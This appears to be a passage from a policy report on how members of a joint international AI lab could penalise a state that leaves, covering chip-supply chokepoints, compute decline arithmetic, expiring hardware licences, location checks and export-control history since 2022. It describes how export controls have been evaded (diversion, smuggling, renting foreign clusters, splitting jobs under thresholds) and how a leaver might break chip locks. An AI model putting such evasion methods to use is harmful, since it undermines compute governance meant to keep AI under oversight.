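| Input | Concentration | Main suppliers | Holder states |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | One firm has about 86% | Nvidia | United States |
| Chip design software | HHI 2,030 | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany |
| Making the most advanced processors | Taiwan has about 92% | TSMC | Taiwan |
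| Advanced packaging | HHI 8,100 | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | HHI 4,174 | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| EUV lithography | HHI 10,000 | ASML | Netherlands |
| Chipmaking equipment overall | Five firms have 70% | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron, ASML | United States, Japan, Netherlands |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms have 90% | Shin-Etsu, Sumco and others | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea |
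| Cloud computing | HHI 1,410 | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States |
| Gallium | HHI 9,804 | Chinese refiners | China |
| Rare-earth processing | HHI 8,100 | Chinese refiners | China |

Some of these entries are less certain than they look. The figure for Taiwan's share of advanced processors comes from 2021 research, and TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which shifts some control from Taipei to Washington. The Netherlands is the holder state for EUV machines, but ASML gets their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and makes their light sources in California, so Germany or the United States could also stop production.

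### Who would have to cooperate

An AI chip has to go through every stage of production, so the members can deny chips to a state that leaves if all the suppliers of just one essential stage refuse to serve it. One government can do this alone if it controls the whole stage, but if three governments share control, all three have to agree, and any of them can undermine the others by supplying the leaver.

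Either the United States or Taiwan could stop most sales of finished AI chips on its own. American companies design the chips, and the foreign direct product rule extends US authority to those made in Taiwan. Taiwan could stop them at the factory or the port. In practice, the United States would probably decide, because Taiwan depends on it for defence and would be reluctant to hold back chips that the United States wanted delivered.

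The Netherlands could not easily stop such a sale, even though nobody can make the chips without ASML's machines, because TSMC already has them. The Dutch government could refuse to service the machines or to license new ones, but this would hurt all of TSMC's customers, including the other members. South Korea has a similar problem with memory, most of which goes to Taiwan for packaging before anyone knows which country will get the finished chip. It could attach conditions to its sales, but it would need Nvidia and TSMC to follow them. A government that controls a late stage of production can choose whom to punish much more easily than one that controls an early stage.

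Early suppliers have the advantage in chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands could on its own deny a departing state the machines for making the most advanced chips. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States would have to cooperate to deny it the equipment for older chips too, because some of their products compete.

Rented compute and hosted models have many more sellers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the five largest cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Others owned the remaining 29%, and some of them are outside any likely group of members. A small state could rent all it needed from a few of these.

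Hosted models are even harder to deny. Chinese developers' models, which anyone can download and run, made up about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Akimitsu warns that this is a snapshot of one platform, but the figure suggests that a bank cut off from an American model could find another within weeks, so losing hosted models would be the fastest penalty to take effect but also the easiest to get around.

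If China had chips to spare, it might sell them, as well as models, to a state that left the lab. It probably has few to spare at the moment, since Huawei's large data centre at Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of the world's biggest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Which members could be penalised

Of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would be the easiest to penalise. None of them controls any stage listed in the table, so the other members could cut one of them off without disrupting their own supply of chips. The United Kingdom comes closest to having a way to retaliate, because Nvidia's server processors use designs from the British company Arm, but existing licences would probably keep those processors in production for some time.

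Penalising South Korea would hurt the other members far more. Suppose it left, the members stopped selling it AI chips, and it stopped exporting high-bandwidth memory. Micron, which has about 21.5% of the market, would be the only remaining supplier. If the members had no stocks and memory limited production, they could make only about a fifth as many AI chips until Micron built new factories, which would take years. South Korea's memory companies would also lose their best customers. Both sides would have such strong reasons to settle that a South Korean government might expect the members to drop the penalty, or never impose it.

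If the Netherlands left, Dutch AI developers would feel the loss first, since they would get no more new chips. ASML's existing machines in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would keep working for a while without Dutch parts and engineers. After that, the remaining members would be worse off than the Netherlands, because they could not make the most advanced chips at all. They could threaten to withhold the mirrors and light sources ASML needs, but then nobody would get new machines. Excluding Dutch suppliers from the shared industry, the fourth loss in a lab's penalty, would make no sense, because the members have nowhere else to buy EUV machines.

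Timing would also help the United States if it left. It could close the other members' accounts with American cloud companies within days and stop their next deliveries of chips. The other members could withhold Dutch machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory. Losing the memory would slow production of new chips fairly soon, but the United States would still have by far the largest stock of computing power. Because the other members would feel the damage within a week and the United States would feel most of it only after a year or more, the dispute would probably end on American terms.

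If a state that controls one of these inputs left, its departure would also weaken the penalty for the next state to leave, because the threat loses much of its force once a few suppliers drop out.

### China's refined minerals

China produces 87% of the world's silicon metal and 79% of its tungsten. It processes 93% of the graphite and 90% of the rare earths, and refines 79% of the cobalt. Silicon and tungsten go into chips, and the others mostly into batteries, magnets and the power supply of data centres. If China stayed outside the lab, the members could not withhold these minerals from a state that left, but China could withhold them from the members. It has already restricted exports of gallium.

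If China joined and then left, the members could withhold chips and machines from it, and China could withhold minerals from them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI research that found China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain. This is some reason to think China would be hurt more.

China's control of minerals depends more on its refineries than on its reserves. It has about 32% of the world's graphite reserves but only 1.3% of its cobalt reserves. Akimitsu finds that, for every mineral with reported reserves and refining data, reserves are the least concentrated, mining is more concentrated, and refining is the most concentrated. Other countries could therefore build their own supply, but turning a known deposit into a mine takes four or five years, and a newly discovered one takes a decade or more.

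Stockpiles could cover part of that time for the minerals needed in small amounts. The world produced about 909 tonnes of gallium in 2025, so several years' supply for the members' chip industry would fit in a warehouse. The members would have to buy it while China was still selling. A similar stockpile of copper or graphite would be impractical, because the world uses millions of tonnes of them.

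### How fast each loss acts

A state that rents its compute would feel the penalty within days. Its developers would lose training runs in progress, and perhaps any data they had not backed up. Users would lose access to hosted models just as quickly. They could replace many of these with downloadable models, but only if they had the hardware to run them.

A cutoff of new chips would take effect at the next delivery. A company that had just filled a data centre might notice nothing for a year, while one waiting for its first shipment would have an empty building. Factories could use up their stocks of spare parts and take some from idle machines, but the machines still running would drift out of adjustment and break down more often. The most complex machines would probably have these problems within months, especially if they relied on the manufacturer's engineers.

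Supplier contracts would take the longest to end. A chip factory tests a new chemical or part extensively before using it, because a small impurity can ruin many chips. The members would therefore keep buying from the departing state's companies until they had approved replacements, perhaps for several years. During that time, the penalty would work mainly by discouraging investment in those companies.

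The share of its compute that a state rents could matter more than any other factor. A state that rents 80% of its compute from members and owns the rest would drop to 20% of its former compute in the first week after leaving. By the calculation below, a state that owned all its hardware would fall that far behind the members only after about two years of a chip ban. Governments that want to be free to leave might therefore care less about making chips than about owning the ones they use.

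### A leaver's hardware after three years

Consider a leaver that owns all its chips and can buy no more. It loses 10% of them every year, while each remaining member doubles its computing power. After t years, a leaver that began level with a member has

(0.9 / 2)ᵗ = 0.45ᵗ

as much computing power as that member. This is 45% after one year, 20% after two and 9% after three. The leaver still has 0.9³, or 73%, of its original hardware, so nearly all of the gap comes from the members' growth.

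An annual loss of 10% is plausible. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, faulty processors and memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, a yearly rate equal to about 9% of the chips. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, and a state that left the lab could also run its chips more gently to make them last. In their 2025 accounts, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of servers over five to six years. At a loss of 10% a year, half the chips would still be working after six and a half years.

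Members' computing power could grow faster than the example assumes. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. Electricity could also slow members' growth, since a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu.

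| Growth of each member's compute | Leaver's relative position after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 60% | 36% | 22% |
| Doubles every year | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| Triples every year | 30% | 9% | 3% |

A state could gain some time by stockpiling before it left. If members double their compute every year, a state that bought twice its normal stock would postpone its decline by a little over ten months. That would almost make up for a year without deliveries, so a long notice period with no limit on purchases could undo much of the penalty's early effect. But a single stockpile would not help for long if the members kept adding compute.

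### Keeping pace or keeping a capability

A state that left would get more out of the hardware it kept as AI became cheaper to run. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They compared the lowest cost of reaching particular scores at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the fall at about 47% per quarter since 2023.

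In one example, a model released in January 2025 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall that was much faster than the average.

A state that left with old chips would not get the full benefit of falling AI prices, because some of the fall comes from better hardware. Roodman and Bye calculate that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute. If that compares the exponential rates, compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year (13^(1/6) ≈ 1.5), which would leave about 8.5-fold for everything else, including better algorithms, smaller models and lower profit margins. The split is very rough, and the two parts are not really separate, because companies often make a small, cheap model by training it on the output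 of a large one, which needs a lot of new hardware somewhere.

But the leaver needs far less than an 8.5-fold gain. To do the same work with 10% fewer chips each year, it only needs software to become 1.11 times as efficient each year. Other estimates of the fall in cost vary widely, but even a low one is well above this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another set. Even if we take the lower figure and divide it by 1.5 to remove the gain from better hardware, the leaver's ageing chips could do almost twice as much work at the same level after a year.

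The leaver would also need the better software, and it could probably get any fixed level of capability in time. Epoch AI finds that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If that continued, a state that lost access to the members' hosted models could, a year later, run something about as good as those models had been on its own machines. The members could slow this only by persuading developers everywhere, including in China, to stop publishing their models.

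Better software would not help the leaver catch up, because the members would use it too, and on hardware that had doubled. If both sides had the same software, the leaver would still be at 45% after one year and 9% after three. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because the lab would keep its best methods to itself.

The penalty would therefore mostly stop a state that left from keeping pace. The state would not lose a fixed level of capability for long unless it had almost no hardware of its own. A ministry could go on using a model to translate documents, for example, which might be acceptable to a government that left to save money but not to one that left to win a technological race. Some ordinary uses also depend partly on keeping pace. A bank's defences, for instance, have to keep up with hackers' models.

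This is less reassuring if the members fear what a leaver might build. Forethought's plan would require permission for training runs above 10^27 FLOP. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, and training typically uses about 40% of that capacity. A leaver with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in about nine and a half months. After three years without new chips, it would have 73,000 left, and the run would take 13 months. The members would be far ahead by then, but the penalty would do little to prevent such a run, which matters if runs of that size are dangerous today.

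### Licences that expire

The members could disable chips they had already delivered if those chips needed a licence to keep working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rates how ready each is. One is James Petrie's design, which puts thousands of small security blocks inside a chip. Each block keeps an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off circuits the chip needs.

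To renew the allowance, a block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it returns a licence with a digital signature that covers that number. The block checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer stored permanently in the chip, and then adds to the allowance. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old licence. With 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, the system would use about half a per cent of an H100's transistors.

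If licences lasted three months, none of the leaver's licensed chips would be running after three months, whereas 73% would still be running after three years under a ban on new chips. The leaver would also lose the fixed level of capability that such a ban leaves intact.

Other designs would put a separate guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it could monitor everything going in and out. This would be easier to protect physically, but an attacker would need to defeat only one component, and nobody has established how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest option would be to adapt the performance counters already in H100s. Ansari thinks these would be the weakest against a determined owner, because engineers designed them for finding faults and software can access them.

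Ansari says on-chip metering of computation still needs research and development, and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it. The chips would then need another four years to spread widely enough to matter. A lab that began now could therefore expect to wait five and a half to eight years, and chips sold before the metering was developed would not have it. Ansari worries that the concentration in chipmaking, which the scheme depends on, may not last much longer than that wait.

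A leaver is also a harder opponent than the ones such systems would usually face. Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than unbreakable hardware. This is sensible for checking on members, who have something to lose if an inspector finds a broken seal. A state that has openly left and already lost its access to new chips has much less to lose, and could openly put its best engineers to work on breaking the locks. To constrain such a state, the locks would have to hold up against a government that owned the chips and had years to study them.

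Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Customers would also worry that whoever held the signing key could stop their data centres over an unrelated dispute. The members could divide the key so that a licence lapsed only if several governments refused to renew it. But every member would still run its AI on hardware that others could turn off, which is a strong reason to look for hardware without the lock.

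### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are much closer to general use. In a typical scheme, a server at a known place sends a request to a chip, which replies with a signature only that chip can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the request cannot have come through fibre from more than 100 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the position further.

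Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Canada from China, but not a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. It gave no start date. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records feed audits by BIS. That is a small share of the millions of such chips Nvidia has sold. Nvidia will also apply the government's new remote-access rules worldwide,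 according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

The Chip Security Act, the third of the chip bills meant for the annual defence bill, would make some form of checking compulsory, but it is not yet law. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether someone had illegally diverted them (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

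The department would choose the mechanism, which need not be in the chip. Either location signals or periodic inspections of the buyer's site would qualify. Rehman objects that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track the chips.

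For a joint lab, such a law would mainly help enforce a ban on new chips. If a company in a third country resold its chips to the leaver, the seller could find out and stop supplying that company. The law would do nothing about chips the leaver had bought lawfully while it was a member, because those chips would be at their recorded locations. To switch them off, the lab would need both the locks and a contract, made before the chips arrived, in which the buyer agreed that they would stop working if its government left.

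## What chip, cloud and model cut-offs since 2022 have shown

Since 2022 the United States has restricted other countries' access to AI chips, chipmaking equipment and rented compute, and for a few weeks in 2026 it cut them off from two AI models. These cases are evidence about whether a government that controls a chokepoint will use it, how long it keeps the restriction in place, and how other states react, although none of the countries affected was leaving a joint lab.

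### The controls on China

In October 2022, BIS began requiring licences to sell China the fastest AI chips and the equipment for making advanced ones, and its policy was normally to refuse them. Nvidia then made slightly weaker chips for its Chinese customers. When BIS restricted those too in October 2023, Nvidia designed an even weaker one, the H20. BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024. Throughout, Chinese companies could lawfully buy whatever fell just below the limit.

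The oldest restriction, on ASML's EUV machines, has lasted best. In 2019 the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to keep the machines out of China, and ASML has never shipped one there. According to a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. The committee is campaigning for tighter controls, so it has reason to stress the success of broad bans and the failure of narrow ones.

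Controls on older lithography machines were narrower, applying only to certain Chinese factories. China's share of ASML's sales of these machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, the committee found, and Chinese companies spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment and services in 2024. Much of this buying looks like stockpiling. Five companies already under American restrictions were among the suppliers' biggest customers.

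The committee also cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese factories had upgraded old ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers. The machines could then make 7-nanometre chips for phones and AI. If a departing state could find similar help, its factories might keep running for years after losing the manufacturer's servicing.

### How chips and computing power got through

In one of the largest known leaks, Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, ordered nearly three million parts from TSMC as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei, which American rules had cut off from TSMC since 2020. Researchers found one of the parts inside a Huawei AI processor in October 2024. Huawei's 910C processor uses two of them, so the diverted parts were enough for almost 1.5 million processors. By comparison, American officials estimated that Huawei could produce no more than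 about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025.

Smuggling is much harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The court cases involve fewer chips. In August 2025, American prosecutors charged two people in Los Angeles with exporting restricted chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China, in a scheme that sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia.

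Investigations can be slow even when officials already suspect a company. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

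Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad without smuggling them, because until November 2026 American rules mostly covered where a chip went and not who used it. The House Select Committee cites reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was arranging to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in a Malaysian data centre that cost more than $2.5 billion. Those chips have roughly the computing power of 80,000 H100s. Alibaba reportedly trained its latest models in South-East Asia for the same reason.

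There is no good total for rented compute, but a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies gives some idea of its scale. Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At about $70,000 per chip, which is what the Malaysian project cost, that would be between 600,000 and 900,000 chips. This estimate is very rough, since the forecast may include sales to other customers in the region, but it suggests that more compute now gets around the chip controls through renting than through smuggling.

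Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. The training may have happened in data centres abroad. If so, the ban was much more effective at keeping the chips out of China than at stopping Chinese developers from using them.

The November rule should make this harder, though customers could split up their work. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports a concern among export-control specialists that a developer could spread a large job over about ten clusters to stay under a limit. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a customer could still rent from ten unlinked ones, each just below the threshold of roughly 760 H100s, and use about 7,600 in all. Training a single model that way would be slow and awkward.

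Closing one route to compute also sends customers to another. Tang and Tran expect tighter cloud rules to increase smuggling, and freer chip sales to reduce demand for rented compute. The members of a joint lab would therefore have to cut off a leaver's chips and cloud access together, or the leaver would switch to whichever was still available.

Countries along these routes have cooperated to some extent. Singapore investigated whether Megaspeed had made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia, and Malaysia said in November that it would not let anyone use its territory to get around export controls. But Malaysia has also gained billions of dollars of investment from data centres with Chinese customers. If a state left a joint lab, third countries would face the same choice between keeping the lab's goodwill and doing business with the state that left.

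### Two bans that became licensed sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would allow sales again, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. By then, the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip, saying it might not be secure.

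The next reversal came in December 2025, when Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. BIS made this official on 13 January 2026 by replacing its presumption of denial with a case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify that sales to China would not seriously delay American orders and would stay below half of comparable American sales. They also had to identify remote users. The chips would pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan, so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

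Tang and Tran cite an estimate that these terms would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make in 2026. BIS had discretion over each sale, and its leadership seems to have favoured approval. The Information reports in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to work faster on the applications.

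In July 2026 more Chinese companies had licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries were still negligible, as Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. ByteDance and Tencent got the first deliveries in August. Each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of that allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

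Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or around 80,000 chips if each cost about $30,000. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

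The Chinese government had already limited the sales itself, reportedly approving some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum amount of Chinese hardware. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. A joint lab's offer to restore a former member's chip supply might likewise be worth less to that state than the supply was before the cut-off.

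These episodes also show why a penalty of this kind has to hold continuously, since a state keeps the chips it receives while a ban is relaxed. At the failure rate assumed earlier, about 58,000 of those 80,000 chips would still be running three years later. That many chips would matter little to China, but they could supply a smaller state's national AI programme.

The tariff and the revenue share also give a government a reason to keep granting exceptions, because it earns money from them. A lab could reduce this incentive by requiring members to pay any such income into a common fund, but companies that want to sell would still press for exceptions.

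### National quotas that never took effect

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have limited how much computing power most countries could buy. It is the closest thing yet to a system that ties a state's access to compute to its standing with the United States.

Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not buy them. Most other countries could import up to the equivalent of 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if they signed an agreement with the United States. A company could also buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Large cloud companies with trusted status could build more, but put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country in this middle group.

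The quotas were small compared with some of the leaks. ByteDance's chips in Malaysia would have exceeded the basic quota for the whole country, and the middle estimate for smuggling into China in 2024 is nearly three times the quota. Leaks that meet only part of China's needs could therefore meet all the needs of a medium-sized state that left the lab, although the state would need time to find middlemen.

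Countries in the middle group objected at once. India and Israel complained about their status (Carnegie Endowment, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, and the European Commission protested that the rule divided the single market. The rule offered larger quotas in return for an agreement but did not explain how a country could join the favoured group.

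BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, days before companies had to start complying. It formally rescinded most of the framework only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The quotas never took effect, so nobody knows whether they would have held or how far countries would have gone to escape them.

A series of separate deals followed. In the same week that BIS dropped the framework, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for one of the world's largest AI data-centre campuses, in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates had been in the middle group, and now had a route to far more chips than its quota without joining anything. A joint lab would have less to withhold from a departing state if that state could make a similar deal.

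The Carnegie article also considers what might happen if the United States restricted its closest allies' access to chips. Japan and the Netherlands could stop cooperating on chipmaking equipment, or even drop their existing controls on China. Other countries would have a strong incentive to help Chinese chipmakers, because China might become their only dependable supplier. This is a forecast, but a joint lab that penalised one of its holder states would run the same risk.

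### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the administration worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safety restrictions. Anthropic thought the flaw was too narrow to justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

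The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Access partly returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

This was an unusually clear test of how fast a government can cut off hosted models. It took one day, even though export law was poorly suited to such services, but Americans lost access along with everyone else. To cut off only one state, a joint lab would have to know beforehand which accounts belonged to that state's people and companies. Otherwise it might have to choose between a slow penalty and one that also affected its members.

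Allied politicians reacted angrily. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that UK hospitals had been testing the model when a foreign government switched it off. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions, which they argued had taken the best tools away from defenders.

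European governments were already turning towards sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run or build without depending on foreign suppliers, before the order. The European Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package earlier in June, and Canada published a national strategy with similar aims at about the time of the order. The order gave supporters of these plans a better argument, but it is hard to say how much effect it had on what governments did. Seven EU members launched EFAI, their joint research laboratory, in December, and they might well have done so without it.

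Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries could become fully independent. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that pace, a programme that can afford to train one today would need 8 to 43 times as much money to train one in three years' time. Running models on a country's own computers is far more achievable than training them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, pool computing power with their neighbours, and keep open models ready as a backup.

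The backup would have been useful in June, but less capable than the American models. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, on a simulated attack against a company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the leading American models, with their safeguards turned off, completed 28.5. Security teams use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems, so a team that lost the American models would have noticed the difference, though someone who used them to summarise documents might not have.

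Two weeks after the order, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group, while its own sovereignty plans were still under discussion. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the group as a way to strengthen supply chains and cooperation among trusted partners. The EU was apparently willing to deepen its ties with the United States, the country most able to impose another cut-off, while preparing for one.

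### Pax Silica has nothing to enforce

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals, energy and AI infrastructure. Seven countries signed its declaration at first, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. The members include Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also counts Taiwan. The group therefore includes almost every government that controls a chokepoint in chipmaking.

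Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some commentators have described Pax Silica as a club whose members could use those chokepoints against outsiders, though the State Department presents it as mainly about AI. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, would not require members to use chokepoints against outsiders. For AI technology, the signatories promise only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". They also support cooperation on investment, infrastructure and the protection of sensitive technology. The declaration sets no quotas or duties and has no withdrawal procedure or penalty for leaving, so a government could leave without breaking any promise in it.

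The State Department has considered making countries choose between Pax Silica and China's rival framework. In August 2026, Reuters obtained a draft letter telling the 35 countries that had signed a related American statement on AI that they could not belong to both. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in chips, had joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese framework.

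Pax Silica members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, which they would lose if excluded. Stanciuc's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026) describes exclusion as the threat behind the letter. But the draft letter did not make the declaration binding, and Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send the letter or whether its wording would change. The condition also applies only to joining a rival group, so a country that left Pax Silica and joined nothing else would not trigger it.

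In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a further Pax Silica agreement to prevent the transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). A $250 million fund has also been proposed, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that it is unclear where the money would come from.

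Singapore's experience that week shows that membership guarantees little. A founding member of Pax Silica, it signed the new declaration at almost the same time as BIS's November rule made it one of the five countries newly subject to licences for advanced chips. A joint lab could not easily threaten to cut off chip access for a state that left if members could lose it anyway.

The first government to consider leaving Pax Silica might do so for reasons largely unrelated to chips. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. If a future Philippine government withdrew, the other members would have to work out a response from scratch.

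### Retaliation with rare earths

A large country with chokepoints of its own can use them to put pressure on other countries, as China did in 2025. In April, during a tariff war with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Car makers in several countries soon ran short of magnets, and some halted production. China and the United States then negotiated a partial resumption of supplies.

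A second round began that autumn over export controls. On 29 September, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half owned by them, which added thousands of subsidiaries. On 9 October, China announced controls on more rare earths and on foreign products that contained even small amounts of Chinese ones. It would decide licences involving the most advanced chips case by case. China's new rules worked much like the American foreign direct product rule.

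Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but the two sides settled within weeks. After he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, China suspended its October rules for a year. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended the subsidiary rule for the same period, about six weeks after the rule began. China's retaliation had helped to bring about that suspension. The older restrictions on AI chips stayed in place, at least until Trump approved exports of the H200 in December.

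The truce has not ended retaliation. In August 2026, China tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States and took several other steps in response to measures by two American agencies. Its commerce ministry called the response "generally restrained" and threatened to do more if the United States went further, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

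BIS's rule on rented computing power tested the truce again in November. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry used that phrase to describe the rule. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted. Two days later, on 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to maintain the truce, which expires in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they left the dispute over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

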